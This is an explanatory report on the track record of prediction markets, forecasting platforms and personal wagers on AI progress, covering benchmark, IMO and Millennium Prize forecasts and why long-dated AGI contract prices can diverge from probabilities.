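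The comparison is a little unfair to the traders, because nobody knows a topic's base rate until its markets have settled. But the analysis may also favor them, because it left out markets that lasted less than a week or ended with fewer than three traders. A reader pointed out that nobody could have known either fact at the time of the early trades. The author accepted the criticism and began to redo the work.

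The accuracy of prices depended heavily on how long a market ran. Across all subjects, when a market would take about a year to settle, its price a few days after opening contained almost no information beyond the base rate. These long markets had the most accurate prices just before they settled, probably because the news had nearly decided them by then. Early prices were also too high by about eight percentage points on average, and halfway prices by about six, partly because of 6,082 markets on New Year's resolutions, only 16% of which ended in "yes". The analysis gives no such figure for AI markets alone, so we can't tell from it whether Manifold's traders, unlike most of the scored forecasters, expected too much of AI.

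On Manifold, the person who creates a market usually also decides its outcome, and AI questions often call for judgement. The creator of one market on leading language models thought OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was disappointing, but waited for its benchmark results before settling the market. If a creator judges wrongly, the error affects the traders' scores.

### Real-money contracts

No one seems to have published a score for Polymarket's or Kalshi's AI questions alone. The closest figures come from Brier.fyi, which groups markets on the same event across platforms to compare them fairly. Servan-Schreiber cites its scores for science, technology and health, which are 0.103 for Polymarket and 0.192 for Kalshi, using the price halfway through each market's life.

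The gap looks large, but the category includes only about 28 Polymarket markets (11% of the 259 in the comparison) and 37 Kalshi markets (20% of 183). If one outcome that Polymarket's traders had put at 90% had not happened, Polymarket's average would have risen by almost 0.03, and three such misses would have nearly closed the gap. The questions also differ between the platforms, and an unknown share of them concern vaccines or space launches rather than AI.

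In *Calibration City*, the tracker's pseudonymous developer, wasabipesto, reports that Metaculus, where nobody bets, did best on scientific topics. Ryan Kidd, who helped fund the project, hoped it would track AI forecasts in particular. But he worried that the AI questions he cared about would take many years to settle and that a record built on short-term markets might not apply to them, and the developer agreed.

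No published analysis, including the larger studies, appears to report separately on AI contracts that ran for more than a year. Le could not place 42.5% of Polymarket's contracts, including some on technology launches, in any of his subject groups. His longest time category covers every trade made more than a month before the contract closed, so it combines trades made five weeks before closing with trades made two years before. *The Price is (Almost) Right (2026)*, a Princeton student's thesis on 188,509 settled Polymarket markets, finds that in every subject area it covers, prices are too close to 50% and the error grows at longer horizons.

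Much of the betting on AI concerns near-term events. For example, Polymarket has offered a contract on which model would be the best on 16 May 2026. Struct, a site that lists trades, shows people paying between 96 and 99.9 cents to bet against models that had almost no chance. A 99% forecast that comes true has a Brier score of 0.0001, where 0 is perfect, so a platform with many such contracts can have an excellent average even if its traders predicted nothing difficult.

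Contracts on which model will lead at the end of a year require more foresight. PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that on 24 March 2026 traders gave Anthropic's Claude a 97% chance of being the best model at that moment. For December, they gave Claude 48% and OpenAI 14%. DeFi Rate, a trade site, reports that on 24 November Google models held the top three places on the text leaderboard of Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. If Google still leads at the end of the year, the 48% forecast will score 0.23, about the same as a 50% forecast would have.

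The same site shows how much the result of a bet can depend on the contract's wording. Polymarket's contract pays out on the company, so a bet on Google wins if any Google model finishes first. Kalshi's contract pays out on a single model, so a trader who bet on Google's Carbon would lose if Google's Neon finished first instead, despite being right about the company.

People bet more money on release dates. Bets on one OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million, according to The Information. Traders with inside knowledge have an advantage in these markets. The newsletter The Deep View reported suspicions of inside knowledge when a group of traders made over $10,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December.

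Few people doubted that OpenAI would one day release a GPT-6, so traders who paid about 8 cents for "yes" on a release by 30 June 2026 were betting on when it would come out. Market prices seem to predict timing poorly. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) examines Polymarket contracts on the same event with different deadlines. One week before the US struck Iran on 28 February 2026, "yes" cost 20 cents for a strike by that day and 75 cents for one by 31 December. These prices implied a 75% chance of a strike that year and, if one came, a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) that it would come by 28 February.

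Fan and colleagues split the information in the prices in this way for 282 sets of geopolitical contracts and found that only about an eighth of it concerned the date, while the rest concerned whether the event would happen at all. One day before the first report of an event, prices were on the right side of 50% for only 56% of 208 unscheduled events, but for all 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates everyone knew in advance. The study included no AI contracts, but most of the dispute over AI timelines is about timing, and nobody has announced a date for AGI.

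A platform's headline accuracy can mislead. In 2025 Polymarket reported that its prices were on the right side of 50% in 90.4% of markets one month before they settled. But 74% of its yes-or-no markets ended in "no", so someone who always answered "no" would have been right that often without predicting any of the events that happened.

Real-money contracts on AGI are narrow. The Information reported that traders on Polymarket and Kalshi put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in the following year at 11% to 15%. These contracts depend on what the company chooses to announce, so even a settled one would be poor evidence about the technology.

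### The Barnett and Besiroglu bet

The best-documented personal wager on AI progress began in April 2022, when the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They were responding to a LessWrong post that claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, which they thought was strongly overstated. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by a set date.

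| Milestone | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, the exam across 57 subjects | The trend already pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run costing $1 billion or using 10³⁰ operations | Computing power was doubling every six months, which was fast enough |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine steps |
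| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in the APPS benchmark | Incorrect programs could pass its tests |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had been led to believe |
| A robot that washes and puts away dishes reliably at near-human speed | He still thought he was right |
| Tesla cars that make less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most human drivers cover more than that in a lifetime |

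Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against the proposers' $500 that at least two milestones would occur by the start of 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on the longer version, which ran until the start of 2030. To expect a profit, Tomás B. had to think he was more than 50% likely to win, and Helm-Burger more than 75%.

Several readers objected that the offer did not contradict the post. Someone who believes in a 30% chance of dangerous AI has no reason to take a bet that is profitable on average only if a related event is more than 50% or 75% likely. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone with short timelines should think them much more likely than AGI. He also said he had a more than 50% chance of losing the 2030 bet, but that it was still worth making because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

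Barnett grew less confident in the other bet within months. In June 2022, Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH, where the best earlier result had been 6.9%, from a small model, GPT-2. He then put his chance of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one. When he made the bet, he had relied on what others said about the benchmark. He downloaded the problems only two days before writing these estimates, and found that many were simple enough for ordinary mathematical software.

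Barnett was "quite shocked" that he had missed such poor reasoning in almost every prediction. This counts against the idea that betting makes people careful, at least at stakes of $500. But the bet did make him go back and check, and his milestone-by-milestone account of his errors is more detailed than most forecasters give.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, and both paid. Barnett wrote in a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that "my AI timelines were simply too long" and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. Helm-Burger accepted the money early but kept the option of returning it if progress stalled, which it did not. By 2025 AI had reached the benchmark and mathematics milestones, but not the dishwashing robot or Tesla milestones.

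Barnett's lost bet on benchmarks did not settle his views on AGI. After Minerva's result, he moved his median date for AGI only a few years earlier, because he had mainly learned that the MATH benchmark was easy. *Updating my AI timelines (2022)* gave his median for AI that transforms the economy as 2047, about 20 years earlier than before. He defined such a transformation as world output growing by more than 30% in a year or an event of similar importance. His reasons for the change included his experience with ChatGPT, a forecasting model he had built that gave 2037, and almost everyone else moving to shorter timelines. He still thought there was a large gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy, which the bet had not tested.

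### Other wagers

In January 2023, while both of those bets were still open, Barnett took the opposite side in another bet. ChatGPT had earned a D on a labour economics exam set by the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks at least 95% of new technologies greatly overpromise. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, he will give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI of Barnett's choosing by 30 January 2029, and Barnett wins if it gets an A on at least five. Barnett paid his $500 in advance, and another economist can rule on any exam he thinks unfair.

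Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year and a B in three years. He wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that base rates had failed him, but he didn't concede, because he still gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. Barnett had graded the answers himself and also given them an A, though not by a wide margin, according to *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 scored 74 points on a newer exam, on which 50 earned an A.

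Two other bets are much larger. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes one, in which Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus (a trader, not the psychologist Gary Marcus) that the market would crash by the end of 2026. They count it as a crash if at least two of three things happen: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026, so Marcus is almost certain to win.

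In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet a total of $60,000 that US output per person will rise at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against them. Only growth above the previous peak counts, so a rebound from a recession can't win the bet, and AI systems don't count as part of the population. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth (2026)*, nobody has set the money aside, and the parties rely on each other's honour.

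The table gives the break-even chance for the side named first, worked out from the stakes.

| Who bet on the claim, and against whom | Claim | Stakes | Break-even chance | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomás B. v. Barnett and Besiroglu | At least two of seven AI milestones | $500 v. $500 | 50% | 1 January 2026 | Won; opponents conceded in 2023 |
| Helm-Burger v. Barnett and Besiroglu | The same | $1,500 v. $500 | 75% | 1 January 2030 | Won; opponents conceded in 2023 |
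| Barnett v. Caplan | AI gets an A on five of six exams | $500 v. $500 | About 50% | 30 January 2029 | Caplan had not conceded in 2023 |
| Remmelt v. Marcus | AI market crash | $5,000 v. $25,000 | 16.7% | End of 2026 | Almost certainly lost |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v. Moll and Ho | 15% growth in US output per person | $60,000 v. $240,000 | 20% | End of 2033 | Open |

Another well-known bet, between the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is on whether a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029. Traders on Manifold at one point put the chance of a pass at 64%.

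### What a wager can prove

Every even-odds bet between two people has one winner and one loser, so half of the bettors win whether they are skilled forecasters or chose sides at random. Counting wins therefore can't show that people who bet on AI are better calibrated than people who don't. Each result only shows which of the two bettors was closer to the truth on one claim.

With enough bets, researchers could test the odds the way they test market prices. If the odds were accurate, about a fifth of the claims would come true across hundreds of bets with a break-even chance of 20%. The table has only five bets, and two of them depend on the same seven milestones.

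The odds of a bet also show only roughly what each bettor believes. Remmelt thought he had about a 25% chance of winning, and Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4%. At the agreed stakes, Remmelt expected to gain $2,500 by his own estimate and Marcus $3,800 by his. An outsider who saw only the odds would have learned that one man's probability was above 16.7% and the other's below it. Both men published their probabilities, so their forecasts can be scored. If there is no crash, Marcus's squared error will be 0.0016 and Remmelt's 0.0625. Remmelt also called the bet a hedge, meaning that he wanted money to spend on his campaign against AI companies if they became weak. A person who bets for that reason may accept worse odds than his beliefs justify.

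People can be right about the larger question and still lose the bet. Remmelt expects a crash by 2029 and thinks it most likely that investment will collapse while subscription revenue holds up. If that happened before the deadline, he could still lose, because two of his three criteria are about the revenue of AI companies. Barnett had the same difficulty choosing milestones, and wrote that finding good concrete bets on AI timelines was "really damn hard".

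It is also unclear whom the bettors represent. Barnett and Besiroglu's offer was popular on a forum where many members expected AGI soon, but they made bets with only two members. One reader wondered whether people's beliefs differed from the ones they talked about. Barnett thought few people had realised how weak the benchmarks were. Others said that money would be worth little to them if they won, or that tying it up for eight years to earn a third more was a poor investment.

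Both settled bets went to the side that expected faster progress, and Caplan's looks likely to go the same way. This fits the record of the scored forecasters, who have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. But people with short timelines have so far won on tests and exams, which come early. The growth bet covers their larger claim, that AI will soon transform the economy, and it will not settle until early 2034 unless growth takes off sooner.

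## Who came closest when different groups forecast the same AI question?

Most of the records so far come from different sets of questions. It is fairer to compare groups that forecast the same event. Several groups did so, more or less, for two AI benchmarks, the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the first Millennium Prize problem that AI solved.

### The MATH and MMLU benchmarks

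In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a play-money market with cash prizes, of the best AI scores on several benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The June 2022 forecast for MATH, a set of competition math problems, was 12.7%. Google's Minerva model, which also made Barnett less confident in his bet, reached 50.3%. Steinhardt thought that experts, himself included, had been too cautious as well. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons.

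He spread his probability over all the possible scores, so we grade him in the table by the percentile at which each result fell, which is the share of his probability below it. A result at the 50th percentile is in the middle of what he expected, and one above the 95th should be rare. For the 2022 tournament, the table gives the probability that each group put on the outcome, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports it.

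| Forecaster | At stake | Date of forecast | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | Reputation | 17 July 2022 | Result at 41st percentile | Result at 66th percentile |
| Metaculus crowd | Platform score | 17 July 2022 | Slightly higher forecast than Steinhardt's | Slightly higher forecast than Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind traders | Play money, cash prizes | Until 14 August 2022 | Result inside a narrow range | Result far above the range |
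| Tournament experts | Rewards for accuracy and persuasion | October 2022 | 21.4% on the outcome | 25% on the outcome |
| Tournament superforecasters | The same | October 2022 | 9.3% on the outcome | 7.2% on the outcome |
| Best AI score in June 2023 | | | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd slightly ahead of himself, because he had underestimated MMLU by more than he had overestimated MATH.

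Hypermind's traders had four more weeks than Steinhardt or Metaculus and could read both forecasts. In July, Steinhardt had written publicly that the traders' median of 72.5% for MMLU looked too low, since combining two published techniques should already give about 74%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, far outside the range they thought plausible. On MATH they did better than Steinhardt and Metaculus, with a narrower range that contained the result. Steinhardt still ranked them last overall, because a calibrated forecaster should rarely miss by as much as they did on MMLU.

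One person who took part in both the market and the tournament thought the traders were less well informed. This participant also suspected that Hypermind had pulled uninformed forecasts down by showing the current score beside each question. The same person stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did, so at least one potential trader chose not to use information that would have corrected the price. Another reader replied that a prediction market should welcome insiders, and a third said that people who test unreleased models have promised to keep quiet.

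The tournament's forecasts were for 2024 scores, so they can't be ranked precisely against the others. Steinhardt attempted a comparison in August 2023, using the latest Metaculus forecasts in place of the actual scores. A score should pass a calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile only 5% of the time. The Metaculus forecasts gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would pass the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%, and 7% for Steinhardt's own 2024 forecast.

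His median for MATH was almost the same as the experts', at 80.7% against 80%, but his 95th percentile was higher, at 97.5% rather than 95%. He attributed this to practice, because most novices underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be.

Later information helped the superforecasters on MATH. Early in the tournament, their 95th percentile forecast for 2024 was 55%, barely above Minerva's score that summer, and they raised it a great deal by October. The experts did not start with such a low figure, perhaps because they heard about Minerva sooner.

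### Olympiad gold

In November 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how suddenly AI would improve, and looked for a near-term question they disagreed on. They settled on whether AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that an AI gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit of epistemic credit". Someone who had trusted the two men equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because Yudkowsky had given the event a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. If AI failed, that person would trust Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, because Christiano had given failure a 92% chance and Yudkowsky 84%. Money moves between traders who follow the Kelly rule in the same proportions.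 Christiano added that it would be reasonable to shift trust by less, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

He also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Few forecasters say beforehand how a near-term result would change their long-term views.

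A reader then set up a play-money market on the same question on Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Another reader bet the price down from 58% to 40%, calling this "a steal on the merits". The table compares these forecasts with those from the tournament. The event happened, so each group's Brier score, on the 0 to 1 scale, is the square of the probability the group gave to the event not happening.

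| Forecaster | At stake | Date of forecast | Probability of gold | Brier score after the gold of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Reputation | November 2021 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky | Reputation | November 2021 | 16% | 0.71 |
| Manifold traders | Play money | Early 2022 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Tournament experts | Rewards for accuracy and persuasion | October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Tournament superforecasters | The same | October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
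| Manifold traders | Play money | Shortly before the result | 45% | 0.30 |

The market was much closer than anyone else in 2022. But it was new, and a price near 50% can also mean that traders know very little. The reader who bet the price down to 40% made it less accurate.

The price did not steadily improve with more information either. It was about 69% in July 2024, when a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal level, but had fallen to 45% by the eve of the 2025 contest, although Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* notes that DeepMind's system had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. Only one olympiad was left by then, and Christiano had specified that he would give no partial credit and that the AI had to finish each day's problems within the contestants' four and a half hours.

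*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that OpenAI's model met those conditions, working without tools or internet access and writing its proofs in ordinary language. The price jumped to 93% on the news, and the market settled as "yes" after Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano had competed in the olympiad himself, and he thinks this misled him. He first said gold was well over five years away. Within days, after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, he raised his estimate to 8%. He later called his first guess a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are. He had also expected any gold to come from a traditional theorem-proving program in a lucky year, and thought a language model was very unlikely to solve the hardest kind of combinatorics problem.

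Another mathematician, a jury member for a harder competition, commented on Christiano's post that a program could already solve most olympiad geometry problems, and gave AI a better than 50% chance of being able to solve the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024. If AI could do both, it would need only one more problem of medium difficulty for gold. People who knew the contest well could therefore reach either a low estimate or a much higher one.

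At least one person also bet real money. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet against Michael Vassar on terms close to those of a Metaculus question, with a third person ready to judge disputes. AI won the gold medal before the deadline, but the bet has no stated probability that can be scored against the other forecasts.

### A Millennium Prize problem

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for how fluids flow. The result shows that the equations can "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), and the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute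 as subject experts.

Ten weeks later, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

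The forecasts for these events had different deadlines, so the last column of the table converts each one to a yearly chance. This assumes that the chance was the same every year, which is crude but makes the groups' forecasts comparable.

| Forecaster | At stake | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Yearly chance implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold traders | Play money | July 2025 | 31% that AI solves one before 2030 | Solved September 2026 | 8% |
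| Metaculus crowd | Platform score | July 2025 | 27.8% that AI does so alone, with peer review, before 2030 | Solved September 2026; needs peer review | 7% |
| LEAP experts | Later grading, no wager | 2025 | Median 60% that AI solves one or substantially helps by 2040 | Solved September 2026 | 6% |
| Metaculus crowd | Platform score | November 2025 | Riemann hypothesis solved by anyone: median December 2059 | Proved November 2026 | 2% |
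| Metaculus crowd | Platform score | June 2026 | 26.5% that AI does so alone, with peer review, before 2030 | Solved September 2026; needs peer review | 8% |
| Kalshi traders | Real money | June 2026 | 3% that the prize institute makes an award before 2027 | No award by early December 2026 | Different event |

The Manifold price of 31% comes from *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* A separate Manifold market, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, also gave 31% for the years to 2029. In the same month, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was three points lower, on stricter terms. So people who staked play money and people who only wanted a good score had almost the same view.

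The experts disagreed with one another far more than that. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quarter of LEAP's experts gave a chance above 81% by 2040 and another quarter gave less than 30%, or about 10% and 2% a year. Even the optimists expected to wait several years. The panel's median forecast was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and AI passed that score more than three years early.

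These yearly chances are close together, so the result does little to separate the groups. It favors a forecaster who gave 8% over one who gave 7% by a ratio of only eight to seven. It favors the highest forecast, 10%, over the lowest, 2%, by five to one.

The Metaculus crowd's forecast did not improve with time. According to Metaculus, its probability of a solution before 2030 fell from 27.8% to 26.5% over the eleven months to June 2026, and OpenAI announced its solution less than three months later. Only 16 or 17 people were forecasting, so one or two of them changing their minds could have moved the figure. The top forecasters Alexander described that summer were no better prepared, since their 5% chance of a solution by the end of the year is equivalent to about 10% a year.

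Metaculus forecasts were also inconsistent with each other. By January 2025, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* had closed to new forecasts at 58%, for a solution by anyone. In November 2025, a different group of Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of September 2031 for the same event, with only a 25% chance before October 2028. The earlier, higher forecast was more accurate. That November, Metaculus also gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next problem, based on 230 forecasters in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). If the Navier–Stokes solution counts, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.38, worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get.

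The wording of the question matters here as much as it does for AGI. One Manifold market was priced at 50% in February 2026 for a solution before 2035, and its creator ruled that a human could not provide any part of the solution. Alpöge's work with Claude might fail that test, but it clearly meets LEAP's "substantially assists" standard.

The price of the real-money contract is a poor guide to when AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem, because the contract pays only if the Clay Mathematics Institute announces an award. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, which lists Kalshi's prices and rules, says that counterexamples are excluded unless a market specifically allows them. The Navier–Stokes result is a counterexample to the claim that the equations always behave well, so the contract might not pay even if the institute rewards the result. The institute can also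 take years to announce an award. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced his prize in 2010, according to MathWorld, an online encyclopaedia of mathematics. Traders who put the chance of an award before 2027 at 3% will probably be right, although AI solved two of the problems within six months.

### A case where the optimists lost

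In January 2025, Metaculus and Manifold had nearly identical questions with a short deadline, both titled *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. The Metaculus crowd gave a 0.8% chance of a solution before July 2025, while Manifold's price was 8%. AI solved none of the problems by then, and the Metaculus question resolved as "no" with the crowd at 0.1%.

Both forecasts score well, at 0.0001 and 0.0064, but the scored forecasters' probability was ten times closer to zero. Manifold's 8% for less than six months amounts to about 17% a year, twice the yearly chance its traders implied that July for the longer period. Even play-money traders seem to overpay for unlikely outcomes, as Kalshi's customers do. This makes their forecasts worse when the unlikely event doesn't happen, but makes them look better when it does.

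### Stake, knowledge or timing?

Knowledge of the field is the best-supported explanation because the tournament held the other two constant. Its experts and superforecasters answered the same questions over the same months for the same rewards. The probability that experts gave to the actual outcome was 2.3 times the superforecasters' on MATH, 3.5 times on MMLU, 2.2 times on QuALITY (a test of reading long texts), and 3.7 times on olympiad gold.

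By Christiano's arithmetic, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should multiply these ratios and now trust the experts about 65 times as much on AI. But multiplying assumes the four results were independent, and they were close to a single large miss, so the figure should be much nearer the two to four that one question would give. The experts may also have done better because people who work on AI expect more from it, rather than because they understand it better. Metaculus complicates the comparison further, because its crowd matched a specialist on the benchmarks though it wasn't a group of specialists.

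Forecasting later helped only when there was news and the forecasters noticed it. The superforecasters' MATH forecasts improved after they took Minerva's results into account, but an extra month and a public warning did not make Hypermind's traders more accurate on MMLU.

Whether forecasters had a stake explains the ranking least well. Hypermind's traders did best on MATH and worst on MMLU. Manifold's traders were closest on the olympiad, level with Metaculus on the Millennium problems before 2030, and further off on the short-deadline question. Nobody in these comparisons could lose much money, except on Kalshi, where traders were forecasting a committee's decision. The comparisons therefore provide almost no evidence about whether serious stakes would have helped.

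Three events are also too few to rank the forecasters, and the choice of events matters even more than their number. AI did all three sooner than most people expected, and on such questions whoever gives the highest probability comes first, whether from insight or from a habit of giving high probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu's list also included a dishwashing robot. If several groups had forecast that milestone for 2025, the most cautious would have come first.

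## Why can the price of a long-dated AI contract differ from its probability?

Nobody can grade a forecast of AGI yet, so anyone who wants to know when bettors expect it has to rely on current prices. But if a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by a certain date costs 40 cents, bettors may not think the chance is 40%. The event that triggers payment may not be AGI itself. A dollar paid nine years from now is also worth less than a dollar today, perhaps much less if AI has transformed the economy by then.

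### What current contracts pay on

The real-money contracts pay out based on announcements. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives the rules for Kalshi's broadest contract, which settles as "yes" if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI. The announcement must be explicit, so phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. The company need not be a leading laboratory, so a start-up that wants attention could settle the contract, provided major business news sources have covered it.

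Another Kalshi contract pays only if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* Kalshi registered such a contract with the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, under the more exact name "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?", as listed in the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024).

OpenAI came close to claiming AGI on 3 September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) put the phrase in its headline. But when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). His words seem to fall short of Kalshi's rules, but a slightly more direct statement about the same model would have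 made every "yes" share worth a dollar.

Metaculus uses tests instead. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which opened in January 2020, requires a text-based Turing test, a set of common-sense language puzzles, a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. The stricter question adds the model car and harder exams. It can be settled by a demonstration, but Manifold's copy of the rules also accepts a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

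The "yes" price or forecast in the table is the latest available for each question.

| Question | What settles it | Date of reading | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests | July 2026 | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Four harder tests, including the model car | July 2026 | Median November 2030 |
| Manifold, "AGI When?" | A high-quality adversarial Turing test | May 2026 | Expected year 2046 |
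| Kalshi, any company | An explicit announcement | June 2026 | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI's own announcement | April 2026 | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |

Such figures can be unstable. The expected year on Manifold's *AGI When?* market moved from 2032 in December 2025 to 2046 in May 2026, according to copies of the market page. Metaculus's median for general AI moved the other way, from June 2033 in October 2025 to November 2030 in July 2026. It is hard to think of news from those months that would justify delaying the forecast for a Turing test by 14 years.

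Narrow, checkable criteria tend to bring dates forward. A system that can do most cognitive work should pass any fair written test of that ability, but a less capable system can pass too. The chance of a pass by a given year is therefore at least as high as the chance of AGI by that year. This doesn't hold for tests that demand something extra, such as the model car.

The LEAP panel, which uses a broader definition, gave a median date about 20 years later than Metaculus's, though its forecasters are also different people. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the market's creator being unwilling to call the winning system AGI, but there were only seven of them, too few to rely on. Some Metaculus users may also be forecasting their own idea of AGI rather than the written criteria.

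### What waiting does to a price

Suppose a contract has the right criteria and settles in nine years. A YES share pays $1 if AGI has arrived by then, and a NO share pays $1 if it hasn't. Every trader thinks the chance of YES is 40%, a bank account pays 4% a year, and the exchange pays no interest on the money it holds.

At 4% annual interest, a guaranteed dollar in nine years is worth 1/1.04⁹, or about 70 cents, today. For traders who all believe the probability is 40%, a YES share is therefore worth 0.40 × 70 = 28 cents and a NO share 0.60 × 70 = 42 cents. They won't pay more than that for either share, and NO costs 42 cents or less only when YES costs at least 58 cents. If the price of YES is anywhere between 28 and 58 cents, none of them has a reason to bet.

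| Shared belief | YES is worth | NO is worth | YES prices that nobody corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 cents | 67 cents | 4 to 33 cents |
| 40% | 28 cents | 42 cents | 28 to 58 cents |
| 80% | 56 cents | 14 cents | 56 to 86 cents |
| 95% | 67 cents | 4 cents | 67 to 96 cents |

The price can sit anywhere in a range 30 cents wide without giving traders a reason to correct it, whatever probability they assign to AGI. If they think AGI is very unlikely, most of that range lies above their probability, so the price can be far too high, and if they think it almost certain, the price can be far too low. The range is narrower for shorter waits, at 4 cents for one year, 7.5 cents for two and 16 cents for four and a half.

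Real AGI contracts usually pay YES holders as soon as the event happens. If AGI would typically arrive halfway through the nine years, a YES share is worth 34 cents rather than 28, and the gap runs from 34 to 58 cents. Early payment helps people who expect AGI, but sceptics must wait until the deadline to be paid.

Helm-Burger's bet against Barnett and Besiroglu also shows the cost of waiting. He stood to gain a third on his money in nearly eight years, while an account paying 4% would have earned about 36%. Even a certain win would have earned him less than the account if his opponents had not conceded seven years early.

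Contradictory odds can also persist when traders must wait years for a payout. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects odds from Metaculus and Manifold, listed an 80% chance of AGI before 2039 but only 78% before 2040, though the chance can't be lower by the later date. If both figures were market prices, a trader could buy NO on 2039 for 20 cents and YES on 2040 for 78 cents, and be sure of collecting at least $1. But she might have to wait until 2039 to earn those 2 cents, and by then an account paying 4% would have turned her 98 cents into $1.60. Play money earns no interest, but she could use it on markets that settle this month instead.

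### What a dollar will be worth after AGI

A YES share on AGI pays out only if AGI has arrived, and money may be worth more or less then. Suppose a buyer would otherwise spend her money now, and expects a dollar after AGI to be worth half as much to her as a dollar without it. Her YES share is then worth 14 cents instead of 28. A NO share pays out only if AGI has not arrived, so it is still worth 42 cents.

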